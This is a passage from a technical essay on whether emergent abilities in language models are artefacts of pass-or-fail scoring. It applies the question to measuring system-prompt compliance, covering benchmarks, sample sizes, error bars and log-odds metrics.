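Here $y_i$ is the performance of the $i$-th smallest model, and the sign is positive if the best result comes from a larger model than the worst result does. Of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics, at most five showed possible emergence. The researchers also checked a list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei had labelled by hand. Two metrics, exact string match and multiple-choice grade, accounted for more than 92% of the entries. Multiple-choice grade gives a point if the correct option has the highest probability.

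They then rescored tasks on which Google's LaMDA models' scores had jumped under multiple-choice grade, this time using the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared. For a yes-or-no outcome, the Brier score is the squared difference between 1 and the probability the model gave to the correct answer.

This is the weakest of the three tests. Berti and colleagues note that the researchers counted a result as emergent only if $E$ exceeded 100. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would give an $E$ of just 8.5, although most people would call that a jump. This objection doesn't apply to the hand-labelled list, which doesn't use the formula. But the 92% is hard to interpret without knowing how many BIG-Bench results use those two metrics, since a metric used almost everywhere will also be the one used for most of the jumps. The LaMDA check covered three tasks, and Berti and colleagues note that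 one of them had not jumped even under the original score.

Schaeffer and colleagues also raise the possibility that some apparent jumps are due to chance. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, or roughly 88,000 combinations (they say a million). A few of these would probably show a jump even if no ability had emerged.

### Emergence on purpose

In the third test, the researchers tried to make an ability appear to emerge suddenly in image models, where they knew of no reports of this happening. They trained small networks called autoencoders to compress photographs and rebuild them. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. Then they scored each network by the share of photographs it rebuilt with an error below a fixed cut-off. For some cut-offs, the networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly as they grew.

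Requiring several correct answers at once can make steady improvement look like a jump. Transformers (the type of network behind language models) improved gradually at classifying single handwritten characters, but appeared to jump when they earned credit only for classifying several in a row correctly. A family of older image networks showed the same pattern with handwritten digits when credit required six, eight or ten correct answers.

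These experiments show that a cut-off alone can make an ability look emergent, but they can't establish that one caused any particular jump in a language model. Schaeffer and colleagues explicitly leave open the possibility that language models have real emergent abilities.

### Three cut-offs in tests of instructions

Arithmetic has an obvious cut-off, because an answer is either right or wrong. Tests of instruction following have at least three cut-offs, and a single benchmark may combine them.

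A common one is to give credit only if a response meets every constraint. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, introduced IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a short program can check. It has 25 types, such as using no commas, writing more than 400 words, or replying entirely in a given language. The 541 prompts each contain one to three of these instructions, placed in the user's message and not in a system prompt. The researchers reported the share of instructions that a model followed and also the share of prompts in which it followed all of them:

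| Model | Instructions followed | Prompts with every instruction followed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 83.6% | 76.9% |
| PaLM 2 S | 55.8% | 43.1% |

GPT-4's lead grows from 28 points to 34 when a single failure makes the whole prompt count as failed. The effect is modest because no prompt has more than three instructions. With ten independent instructions, a model that follows each one 90% of the time would follow all of them only 35% of the time.

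The instruction-level score is less strict, but it still marks each instruction as pass or fail. A response of 399 words fails the 400-word instruction just as a response of ten words does. The checking program can also be too strict. If the user asks for an email ending in a particular postscript and the model puts that postscript in bold, a simple text comparison records a failure. Zhou and colleagues therefore added a "loose" score, which checks eight versions of each response, some with the formatting or the first or last line removed, and gives credit if any of them passes. This raised the share of prompts passed from 43.1% to 47.0% for PaLM 2 S and from 76.9% to 79.3% for GPT-4. The loose score can also pass responses that should fail, because deleting a line can bring an overlong response under its word limit.

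For system prompts, there are comparable figures from Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SysBench*. They wrote 500 system prompts based on real ones and tested each in a conversation of five turns. On average, 2.4 of the system prompt's constraints applied to each turn. They scored every response in three ways, shown here for the smaller and larger members of two model families:

| Score | Qwen2 7B | Qwen2 72B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
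|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraints met | 47.0% | 79.0% | 66.5% | 76.6% |
| Turns with every constraint met | 26.9% | 64.1% | 46.9% | 60.3% |
| Turns before the first failure | 15.0% | 41.6% | 24.9% | 36.6% |

The larger Qwen2 model is 1.7 times as compliant as the smaller one by the first score and 2.8 times as compliant by the last, on the same responses. Two model sizes are too few to show a jump, but the comparison does show how stricter scoring pushes the smaller model's score toward zero.

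A different cut-off comes from taking only the model's top choice. Greedy decoding does this at every token, which is why the imaginary model in the first section went from never opening in French to always doing so when "Le" overtook "The". Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, puts the general case in one line. If $Z_s$ is a continuous score for a model of size $s$ and $\tau$ is the threshold for success, the test reports

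$$A_s = P(Z_s > \tau)$$

On a single prompt, the score jumps from fail to pass when $Z_s$ crosses a threshold, however smoothly $Z_s$ rises. For compliance, $Z_s$ could be the log-odds of the compliant response, with a threshold of zero. Over a whole probe set, how steeply the pass rate rises depends on how much the prompts vary. Very similar questions with the same instruction to answer in French may all cross the threshold at nearly the same model size, while a mix of easy and hard prompts will cross it gradually. Whether compliance looks emergent in a given set of models can therefore depend on the probe set.

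This cut-off also loses more information than the all-or-nothing rule does. If a model produces a perfect response 1% of the time, repeated sampling would eventually show it. But under greedy decoding, a model that gives the default response only a slightly higher probability will fail every time, and repeating the prompt won't show how small the difference was.

A simple program can't check many instructions, such as one asking for a warm tone, so researchers ask a person or another model to judge whether the response complied. In SysBench the judge was OpenAI's GPT-4o, using a checklist people had written for each turn, and its verdicts agreed with human ones more than 94% of the time. A yes-or-no verdict still contains a cut-off, and researchers don't know exactly where it lies. Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no study of whether human judgments have such thresholds.

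A lenient judge can also make a steep decline look mild. *When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) extended IFEval to as many as ten compatible instructions, placed beside the task rather than in a system prompt. With five instructions, a checking program found that 57.4% of responses followed them all, while GPT-4o as judge put the figure at 81.5%. With more instructions, the program's figure fell to 21.3%, but the judge's fell only to 65.7%.

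### Errors are not independent

The formula $p^L$ assumes that each token is right or wrong regardless of the others. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that this isn't true, but defend it as an approximation that reproduces the published curves.

How much the approximation matters depends on the task. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that only about 5% to 10% of tokens involve a consequential choice, and that the rest mostly follow from what the model has already written. They propose two error rates instead of one:

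$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^{k}\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

In this formula, $k$ is the number of key tokens among $n$, and $e_{\text{key}}$ and $e_{\text{non}}$ are the error rates for key and other tokens. Their paper synthesizes earlier findings, and they acknowledge that nobody has measured all three quantities on one benchmark. If a 20-token response has two key tokens and no errors elsewhere, raising accuracy on the key tokens from 0.80 to 0.99 raises the chance of a fully correct response from 64% to 98%, so the small model no longer looks incapable. If all 20 tokens had the same accuracy, the same improvement would raise that chance from 1% to 82%.

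A reply in French is probably closer to this case than to arithmetic. The first word a model writes, such as "Le" or "The", makes more words in the same language likely. If the opening determines the language of the whole reply, the reply's length contributes little to any artificial jump, which would have to come mainly from the top-choice cut-off. The per-token slip rates calculated above from the Qwen2.5 samples would then be averages that few individual responses resemble.

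Harada and colleagues tested the multiplication rule on prompts with several separate instructions. They measured how often each of six models followed each instruction, multiplied the rates, and compared the product with how often the model followed all of them. With rates measured for each instruction on its own, the prediction was off by an average of 21 percentage points for five instructions and 34 for ten. With rates measured in the full prompt, it was off by 4 points for five instructions and 2 for ten.

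So the failures were close to independent, but each instruction became harder to follow when the prompt contained others. In the researchers' programming tests, for example, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro kept lines under a maximum length 99% of the time when that was the only style rule, and 20% of the time when there were five others. Even within a full prompt, not every pair of instructions fails independently, and *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) reports that some compatible pairs fail far more often than their separate rates predict.

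Schaeffer and colleagues' argument doesn't need errors to be exactly independent. Requiring every part of a response to be right bends the curve whenever errors are at least partly independent. The curve doesn't bend only if errors always occur together, because a response is then as likely to be perfect as any one part of it. GPT-3's accuracy on sums fell roughly geometrically with the number of digits, which suggests that independence was a fair approximation there. For instructions, researchers have to check independence case by case.

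### The logarithmic axis and the wrong digit

Berti and colleagues make two more objections to the arithmetic experiments. One concerns the graph of the results with extra test problems, which has a logarithmic vertical axis, so the step from 1% to 10% takes up as much space as the step from 10% to 100%. On an ordinary percentage scale, accuracy on the longer answers still rises from below 10% in the smaller models to nearly 100% in the largest, and they ask why that shouldn't count as a jump.

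It should, if a jump just means a large rise in accuracy between neighbouring models. Schaeffer and colleagues' own formula predicts a rise of this kind, so their statement that the emergent abilities "evaporate" with better statistics goes too far. Still, the axis suits the question they were asking. Taking logarithms of the formula gives

$$\log P(\text{all correct}) \approx -L\,\ell(N)$$

On a logarithmic axis, the accuracy curve is the loss curve turned upside down and stretched. If small models had lacked the ability, this graph would have shown their accuracy staying at chance. On a linear axis, any accuracy below a few percent looks the same as the baseline. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the ability is not absent in small models, some evidence that it is not unpredictable, and almost no evidence against a steep rise in accuracy.

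The evidence for predictability is itself imprecise. Berti and colleagues observe that some of the curves are irregular and that the paper describes the match with its formula as qualitative, without error bounds or a statistical test. There is also no model between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, so it is unknown how accuracy rose across that 26-fold gap.

The other objection is that edit distance is a poor measure of arithmetic. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724. A model that answers 2724 has one wrong token and gets most of the credit, although it is off by 7,000. An answer of 9725 is off by 1 and gets the same credit. Steady progress in edit distance might mean that models are learning what answers look like rather than how to add.

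That is a good reason not to report edit distance as a measure of skill. Schaeffer and colleagues use it only to check whether the outputs were changing while the exact-match score stayed flat. An exact match requires every token to be correct, so a rising share of correct tokens is progress toward one, even if the numerical error is still large.

The objection is stronger for instructions, where the parts of a response may not add up to compliance. Suppose a system prompt forbids a model to reveal an eight-character password, and the model prints seven of the characters. Giving it one-eighth credit for withholding the last character would not measure anything useful. A useful continuous metric has to track the choice the instruction is about, which here is whether to reveal the password.

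### When only full compliance counts

Someone who deploys a model may not care about partial credit, because if a program reads the output, a missing bracket can make the whole response useless. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024) describes a similar argument from Jason Wei, who holds that the earlier reports of emergence were sound because only the right answer matters in arithmetic. On this view, exact match measures what people want, and the jump in scores is real.

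Schaeffer and colleagues don't dispute that the right score depends on what people want, but they reply that a jump can be important without being a surprise. A developer who knows how the probability of each correct token grows with model size can calculate when whole responses will start to succeed. In an explainer on the debate, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology also says that the main use of continuous metrics is to predict the pass-or-fail results that matter in practice. It adds that Wei and colleagues had already warned in their 2022 catalogue that all-or-nothing scores "may disguise compounding incremental improvements as emergence".

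The reply works only if the forecast is accurate. One difficulty is that multiplying the per-token probabilities, which hides progress in small models, also magnifies forecast errors. For a 20-token response, a forecast of 0.98 for each token gives a success rate of 67%, while 0.99 gives 82%. An error of one percentage point in the per-token probability therefore becomes an error of 15 points in the success rate, which is what the developer cares about.

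It is also hard to choose in advance a quantity that will improve smoothly. According to the Georgetown explainer, researchers devised the continuous metrics only after they had seen the jumps. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine that the abilities remain unpredictable in one sense, because the paper doesn't explain which metrics will show abrupt improvement or when. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that the jump remains on two exam benchmarks even with continuous metrics.

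Developers who write system prompts have one advantage because they know the cut-off before they test anything. They can list the constraints, decide how to check each one and measure how often the model follows each when given the full prompt. Harada and colleagues showed that forecasts from simpler cases can work. They fitted a curve to results for prompts with up to nine instructions, and it predicted the rate of full compliance for ten to within 3 percentage points on average. When they fitted it only to prompts with up to five, the average error was 15 points. However, those forecasts were for the same models given more instructions, and forecasting for a larger model is a separate problem.

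## How many test prompts and models does a claimed threshold need?

To forecast a larger model's compliance with system prompts, researchers first measure compliance in smaller models. If they test too few prompts or model sizes, they can see a threshold that isn't there, whatever scoring rule they use.

### Ten prompts and a false zero

Suppose that a small model follows 10% of instructions, and a researcher tests it on ten prompts, each with a different instruction. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that it fails all ten is

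$$(1-0.10)^{10} \approx 0.35$$

So the ability looks absent in about a third of such tests. A score of 0 out of 10 is compatible with a true compliance rate of up to about 31%. At that rate, the model would still fail all ten prompts 2.5% of the time, which is the usual cut-off for the upper end of a 95% interval. The smaller Qwen2.5 model from the first section stayed in French in 31% of samples, but about one in 40 ten-sample tests would have shown it never staying in French. If a model fails 100 out of 100 prompts, the upper limit drops to 3.6%.

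Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, looked for false zeros by sampling answers to each question until the model got one right, up to about 100,000 times. If a model needs $K$ attempts to succeed $r$ times, its estimated success rate is $r/K$. They trained models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters and tested them on programming and puzzles, with no system prompt. Small models that an ordinary test would have scored at zero succeeded about once in 100,000 attempts, and the rate rose steadily with size. The method works only where random guessing almost never succeeds, so it could be used for an instruction to reply in French but not for one that requires a yes or a no.

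Repeated attempts can't fully make up for having too few prompts. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) splits the variance of an average score into two parts, one from randomness in the answers and one from the choice of prompts. Only the first part shrinks when the model answers each prompt many times. In an example where the prompts' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, unlimited attempts remove two-thirds of the variance, so ten prompts become as informative as 30 prompts tried once each. In the same example, greedy decoding gives the same total variance as one random sample per prompt.

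### A gradual rise that looks like a step

Now take five models, each twice the size of the one before. Suppose that every doubling triples the ratio of compliant to non-compliant replies, and that the researcher gives each model ten prompts. One possible set of results is:

| Parameters (billions) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True compliance rate (invented) | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
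| Compliant replies out of 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 9 | 10 |

When plotted, the scores stay near zero for the first two model sizes, jump by 50 points and soon reach the ceiling. Each of the five scores had at least an 18% chance of occurring, so none is unusual. Although no true gap between neighbouring models exceeds 25 points, there is about a 40% chance that a test like this will show at least one gap of 50 points or more. With 100 prompts per model, that chance falls below one in 1,000.

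The number of prompts needed depends mostly on the size of the difference. To tell apart two models with true rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, a standard formula for the number of prompts per model is

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where $\bar p$ is the average of the two rates. The constant 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Telling 40% from 60% takes about 97 prompts per model. Telling 45% from 55% takes about 392, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number.

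This formula assumes that each model gets a separate set of prompts. Miller recommends giving both models the same prompts and analyzing the difference between their scores on each one, because prompts that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other. If the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5 and similar variances, the variance of the difference halves, and about half as many prompts are enough.

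### Error bars for small tests

Most published error bars for test scores rely on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent results follows a bell curve. For an observed compliance rate $\hat p$ from $n$ prompts, the 95% interval is

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

When a model fails every prompt, $\hat p$ and the width of the interval are both zero, which suggests certainty even if the true rate is above zero. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) checked such intervals on simulated tests with 3 to 100 questions, where they knew the true rate. Even with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

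They recommend either of two alternatives. One is the Wilson interval:

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

The other is a Bayesian interval that treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely before the test. After $s$ successes, the probabilities follow a Beta distribution with parameters $1+s$ and $1+n-s$, and the interval covers its middle 95%. Both are available in standard software. The exact interval behind the figure of 31% never covers too little, but Bowyer and colleagues consider it wider than necessary. The methods give these results for ten prompts:

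| Compliant replies | Central limit theorem | Wilson | Bayesian | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 28% | 0% to 28% | 0% to 31% |
| 1 of 10 | −9% to 29% | 2% to 40% | 2% to 41% | 0% to 45% |
| 5 of 10 | 19% to 81% | 24% to 76% | 23% to 77% | 19% to 81% |

In the example with five models, the apparent leap was from 1 to 6 compliant replies out of 10. The Wilson intervals for those scores overlap (2% to 40% and 31% to 83%), so readers would have had reason to distrust the size of the leap if the graph had included these error bars.

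### A hundred questions under one instruction

All these calculations treat the prompts as independent. Suppose a researcher writes one system prompt, "Answer only in French", and pairs it with 100 questions. This is a reasonable test of whether the model obeys that instruction, but it is closer to a single observation of whether the model follows system prompts in general, because whatever makes the instruction easy or hard affects all 100 results.

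Statisticians describe the loss with a "design effect". If a test has $n$ items in groups of $m$, and results within a group have correlation $\rho$, the test is about as informative as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent items. With all 100 questions under one instruction, a correlation of just 0.1 leaves the equivalent of nine.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect on school mathematics problems, with no system prompts involved. The benchmark has templates, each of which yields many variants of one problem. A small mathematics model answered them, and Qiu repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems from more or fewer templates:

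| Set of 100 problems | Standard deviation of the score | 95% intervals that contained the true score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 templates, 1 variant each | 2.7 points | 99% |
| 50 templates, 2 variants each | 3.9 points | 92% |
| 20 templates, 5 variants each | 6.6 points | 69% |
| 10 templates, 10 variants each | 9.2 points | 51% |

The intervals ignored the grouping, so they stayed about the same width while the scores became more than three times as variable.

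In these problems the correlation within a template was about 0.74. For programming tasks from the same software project, Qiu found a typical correlation of only 0.04. If the correlation within an instruction is between those figures, 100 questions under one system prompt provide as much information as between one and about 20 independent tests. Researchers would need more than one instruction to measure this correlation, because data from a single instruction contain no differences between instructions. When Qiu drew 40 programming tasks from a single project and built intervals by resampling whole projects, none of the intervals contained the true score.

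If a test uses several instructions, researchers can use clustered standard errors, which widen the error bars to account for similarity among questions in the same group. Miller found that this tripled the error bars on one reading test, which has many questions per passage, but widened them by only 10% on another. Bowyer and colleagues warn that clustered standard errors are still too small when the whole test is small. A simpler remedy is to write more instructions and ask fewer questions under each.

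### Ten versions of the same request

Even a probe set with hundreds of instructions usually words each one in only one way. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (December 2025) examines how much that wording matters. Its benchmark, IFEval++, adds nine variants of each of IFEval's 541 prompts, for a total of 5,410. Three variants rephrase the request, three add a compatible instruction, and three either change a detail, such as "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words", or set the same requirement in a different task. As in IFEval, the instructions are in the user's message. The researchers used each model's default system prompt, or left it empty if there was none.

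They tested 46 models with greedy decoding and counted a group of ten as passed only if the model passed every version:

| Model | Original prompt | Original and three rephrasings | All ten versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 90.4% | 78.4% |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 58.0% | 41.4% | 22.2% |

Rephrasing alone cost the small model almost 17 points, although the request had not changed.

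The results also show how strongly outcomes on related prompts are correlated. If the small model had an independent 58% chance of passing each of the ten versions of a prompt, it would pass all ten only 0.4% of the time. If it always passed or failed all ten together, it would pass all ten 58% of the time. The actual figure is 22.2%, so the 5,410 prompts provide much less information than 5,410 unrelated ones, but more than the original 541.

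Requiring success on all ten versions also widens the gap between the models from 38 points to 56. This is the all-or-nothing effect again, applied to a group of prompts instead of the parts of one response.

The wording of an instruction can matter most at the model sizes where compliance is changing. In *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, Farajidizaji and Raina (2026) gave one Qwen3.5 model three wordings of an instruction in the user's message. Its failure rate on one dataset varied across the wordings with a standard deviation of 47 points. A study that used only one of those wordings could have placed the threshold below or above that model's size.

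### Too few sizes, and one training run for each

Testing more prompts makes each point on the curve more precise but doesn't add points. According to Wei and colleagues, DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla came in only four sizes each. On the MMLU exam, the 7-billion-parameter versions of both did no better than guessing. The next sizes up, 280 billion for Gopher and 70 billion for Chinchilla, did much better. The change could have happened anywhere in a 39-fold gap in size for Gopher and a tenfold gap for Chinchilla.

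With gaps that wide between model sizes, researchers can't tell a sudden switch from a gradual rise. Under the gentle rule from the invented example, each doubling in size triples the ratio of compliant to non-compliant replies, so compliance of 5% at 7 billion parameters would rise to about 95% at 280 billion. A sudden switch could produce the same two results. Testing a model with about 45 billion parameters would help, because the gentle rule predicts 50% compliance there, while a sudden switch would probably leave the model near one extreme. If it did, researchers would need another model inside the remaining gap. Even choosing each size based on the last result, they would need four more models to narrow a 39-fold gap to less than 1.5-fold.

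Ruan and colleagues also argue, of the 2022 catalogue of emergent abilities, that a smooth but steep S-shaped curve can look discontinuous when five models span several orders of magnitude. They got smooth curves by pooling 77 models from 21 families. Pooling fills in the missing sizes but can't isolate the effect of size, because the families were trained differently.

Most scaling curves also rest on a single training run per size, because repeating the training of a large model costs too much. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) used transformers small enough to train hundreds of times at each size, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the data. On a counting task, the curve for one seed jumped at a certain size, while the curve for another rose almost in a straight line. A jump between two released models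 could also come partly from luck in training, and no number of test prompts would reveal that. How much luck matters for instruction following in large models is unknown.

### Picking the steepest curve

Researchers often choose which tasks to call emergent after seeing the results, which makes thresholds look sharper than they are. In the invented example with ten prompts per model, the chance that two neighbouring models appear to differ by 70 points or more is about 5%. If 50 tasks followed that same gradual curve, the chance that at least one would show such a difference is over 90%, and a researcher who published only that task would be reporting mostly noise.

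Wei and colleagues sorted 210 BIG-Bench tasks by hand for the catalogue. Two of them agreed on every task they labelled emergent, and they published the full list. They also acknowledged that the labels depend on a subjective judgement of what counts as "near-random" performance. Forty tasks fitted no category, some because they had too few examples to give a clear curve. But some of the tasks labelled emergent also had small test sets. One, on logical arguments, has just 32 examples, so a single model's score can easily be off by 15 points. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* revisited four of the emergent tasks and dropped one, on figures of speech, because its test set was too small and its results too variable.

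Using a formula instead of human judgment doesn't remove the problem. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) selected tasks partly by BIG-Bench's numerical measures of sudden and steady improvement, but found them insufficient and also checked the curves by eye. A better safeguard is to split the prompts in two, using one half to find the steepest task and the other to measure its steepness. Real leaps will appear in both halves, but most chance ones won't.

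### One user, one system prompt

*System Prompt Ignored*, a post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, is an extreme case of all these shortages. The user publicmutiny had told a model with 0.5 billion parameters not to discuss dogs and to talk about cats instead. The model talked about dogs anyway, and publicmutiny asked whether its size was to blame.

One failure in one attempt is compatible with any compliance rate up to 97.5%. More attempts would have settled whether this model obeys this system prompt, but not whether small models in general ignore system prompts. The post also has no larger model for comparison. It appears on the page for the model's base version, which was not post-trained as an assistant. If the user ran that version, the lack of post-training could explain the failure just as well as the model's small size.

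### What a small test can show

Ten prompts per model are enough to show a real difference when one model almost never complies and a larger one almost always does. If two models had the same true compliance rate and the prompts were independent, one would comply with 0 of 10 and the other with 10 of 10 at most about once in 500,000 tests. Even the smaller gap between the two Qwen2.5 models in the French test, 31% against 84%, would take only about 13 prompts per model to detect.

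Small sets can also rank models well. In *LLM Benchmark Compression via Maximum Independent Set Prompt Selection on Proximity Graphs*, Kjorvezir, Djukanović and colleagues (2026) removed 64% to 82% of the prompts from four benchmarks, including IFEval, and the ranking of 66 models hardly changed. Random subsets of the same size preserved the ranking about as well. Cuts of that size would leave roughly 100 to 200 prompts in a benchmark as large as IFEval.

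A claim of abruptness needs more data, because it compares two differences. For three neighbouring sizes with compliance rates $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$, the rise is uneven to the extent that

$$(p_3-p_2)-(p_2-p_1) = p_3 - 2p_2 + p_1$$

differs from zero. The middle rate counts twice, which quadruples its contribution to the variance. With rates near 50% and separate prompts for each model, the variance is three times that of a simple difference between two models. Detecting a 20-point difference between the two rises therefore takes nearly 300 independent prompts per model, instead of about 97. Generating the replies is cheap. It is harder to write several hundred instructions that differ enough to count as independent, and to find a model family with three sizes close to the supposed threshold.

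## How can compliance be measured without a cut-off?

Researchers can learn more from each instruction by measuring the model's probabilities, which show how close a failing model came to complying. *Signal and Noise* (2025) reports the benefit on ordinary benchmarks without system prompts. Replacing pass-or-fail scores with the probability of the correct answer raised the signal-to-noise ratio from 1.2 to 7.0 on a set of school mathematics problems and from 2.0 to 41.8 on a set of programming problems. The improvement was largest on tasks that small models failed completely.

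This approach requires access to the probabilities, so researchers mostly use it on models whose weights anyone can download.

### Five measures

Let $s$ be the system prompt, $u$ the user's message, $c$ a compliant response and $d$ the default response. To score a response, researchers feed its text to the model and record the probability of each token given the tokens before it. This is known as teacher forcing. The log-probability of the compliant response is the sum

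$$\log P(c \mid s,u) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(c_i \mid s,u,c_{<i})$$

It measures how likely the model is to write that exact text. Every token adds a term that is zero or negative, so long texts score lower than short ones. Dividing by the number of tokens $n$ corrects for length. *LUMOS* (2026), which scores answers to questions, converts the average back into a probability:

$$P_{\text{norm}} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(c_i \mid s,u,c_{<i})\right)$$

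Neither measure takes account of what else the model might write. The log-odds do, by comparing the compliant response with the default one:

$$\Lambda_s = \log P(c \mid s,u) - \log P(d \mid s,u)$$

A score of zero means the model is equally likely to write either response. Anything that makes both responses less likely by the same factor cancels out, leaving the choice that the instruction is about.

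To isolate the influence of the system prompt, researchers can score the same response with and without it:

$$\Delta_c = \log P(c \mid s,u) - \log P(c \mid u)$$

The text is the same in both terms, so the effects of its length and any odd wording largely cancel. But the difference measures how much the system prompt influences the model, not how often the model complies. A system prompt that makes a response 100 times more likely raises its log-probability by 4.6, even if its probability only rises from one in a million to one in 10,000. Researchers also have to specify what "without a system prompt" means, since some chat templates insert a default one.

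The log-odds and the changes are related. If $\Lambda_0$ is the log-odds without the system prompt and $\Delta_d$ is the change for the default response, then

$$\Lambda_s = \Lambda_0 + \Delta_c - \Delta_d$$

Suppose two models both end up with log-odds of −1 and so usually give the default response. One started at −2 and moved by 1, while the other started at −9 and moved by 8. The second model responds more strongly to its system prompt but has a much stronger default to overcome. This difference doesn't show up in a pass-or-fail score or in $\Lambda_s$ alone.

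Finally, the Brier score applies when there is a fixed list of possible answers with probabilities $p_i$ that add up to 1:

$$B = \sum_i \left(\mathbb{1}[i = c] - p_i\right)^2$$

The term $\mathbb{1}[i=c]$ is 1 for the compliant answer and 0 for the others. With two answers, half this sum is the squared difference from the third section, $(1-p_c)^2$. The Brier score covers the whole distribution and is bounded, so one very bad result can't dominate an average, as it can with log-probabilities. But the score barely changes during early progress. When the probability of complying rises from 0.1% to 1%, the two-answer score only falls from 0.998 to 0.980. A jump in Brier scores, such as the one reported in the 2024 study of emergence and loss, can therefore follow a long rise in the probability of complying that hardly changed the score.

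### One set of models on four scales

The log-odds $\Lambda$ below are invented for six models of increasing size. If the compliant and default responses are the only two possibilities, the probability of complying under sampling is $1/(1+e^{-\Lambda})$.

| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | −3 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Top choice complies | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
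| Probability of complying | 5% | 18% | 38% | 62% | 82% | 95% |
| Brier score, two answers (lower is better) | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

When we score the models by their top choice, the ability appears all at once between the third and fourth sizes. But the log-odds of compliance differ by 1 between those two models, no more than between any other neighbouring sizes. When we sample responses instead, compliance rises by about 24 percentage points at the same step, which is the largest increase between neighbouring sizes, but not by much.

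If the log-odds had instead been −3, −2.9, −2.8, 2.8, 2.9 and 3, all four rows would have shown a jump in the middle. This is the pattern to look for when testing whether a model's preference really changes abruptly.

Steady movement in log-odds can produce sudden-looking changes in real models too. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, showed Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters up to 128 example exchanges in which the assistant answered yes-or-no questions as a particular persona would, such as a narcissist. They measured the probability that the model would answer the next question in the same way. In some runs they also shifted its internal activations toward or away from the persona. Their formula for the log-odds is

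$$\Lambda = b + a\,m + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

where $b$ is the starting point, $m$ the strength of the internal shift and $N$ the number of examples, while $a$, $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ are fitted constants. The log-odds rise smoothly with the number of examples, but the behaviour changes slowly, then fast, then slowly again. The formula's predictions for settings left out of the fit had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. It also predicted well how many examples it would take for the persona's answer to become the more likely one.

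The experiment shows that log-odds can predict a sudden change in behaviour. However, it used examples instead of a system prompt, and it varied the amount of steering text rather than model size, so it did not test whether log-odds also rise smoothly as models get larger.

### How probabilities can mislead

Any French answer satisfies an instruction to answer in French, so the probability of complying is the sum of the probabilities of all possible French answers. The log-probability of one answer reflects only a tiny part of that sum, and a model could become more compliant by favouring wordings that nobody scored. Even a single answer can correspond to several token sequences. Hu and colleagues point out that GPT-4's vocabulary allows "123" to be written as one, two or three tokens.

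Researchers can limit this problem by asking questions with few possible answers, such as yes or no, or by scoring only the first token of the reply. But a model that answers "yes" to a question about its character may not show that character when it writes freely, as Miehling and colleagues acknowledge. The first token also may not distinguish the two responses, since a model asked for the capital of France can begin with "Paris" in either language.

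Differences in length cause problems even with the per-token correction. Suppose a French reply has 12 tokens and a total log-probability of −12, while the English default has 8 tokens and a total of −10. The French reply scores better per token (−1 against −1.25), but the model is about seven times more likely to write the English one. After dividing by length, a score difference of zero therefore no longer marks the point at which the model becomes more likely to comply.

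Per-token scores can mislead when comparing model families, because each family may split text into tokens differently. If two models give the same sentence a log-probability of −20, but one splits it into 10 tokens and the other into 20, their per-token scores are −2 and −1. Dividing by the number of bytes instead, as *Signal and Noise* did, removes this difference. But bytes aren't a fair basis for comparing languages. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) notes that a character in Khmer script typically takes three bytes and a Latin one takes one. When comparing models from one family on a single text, the total log-probability avoids both problems.

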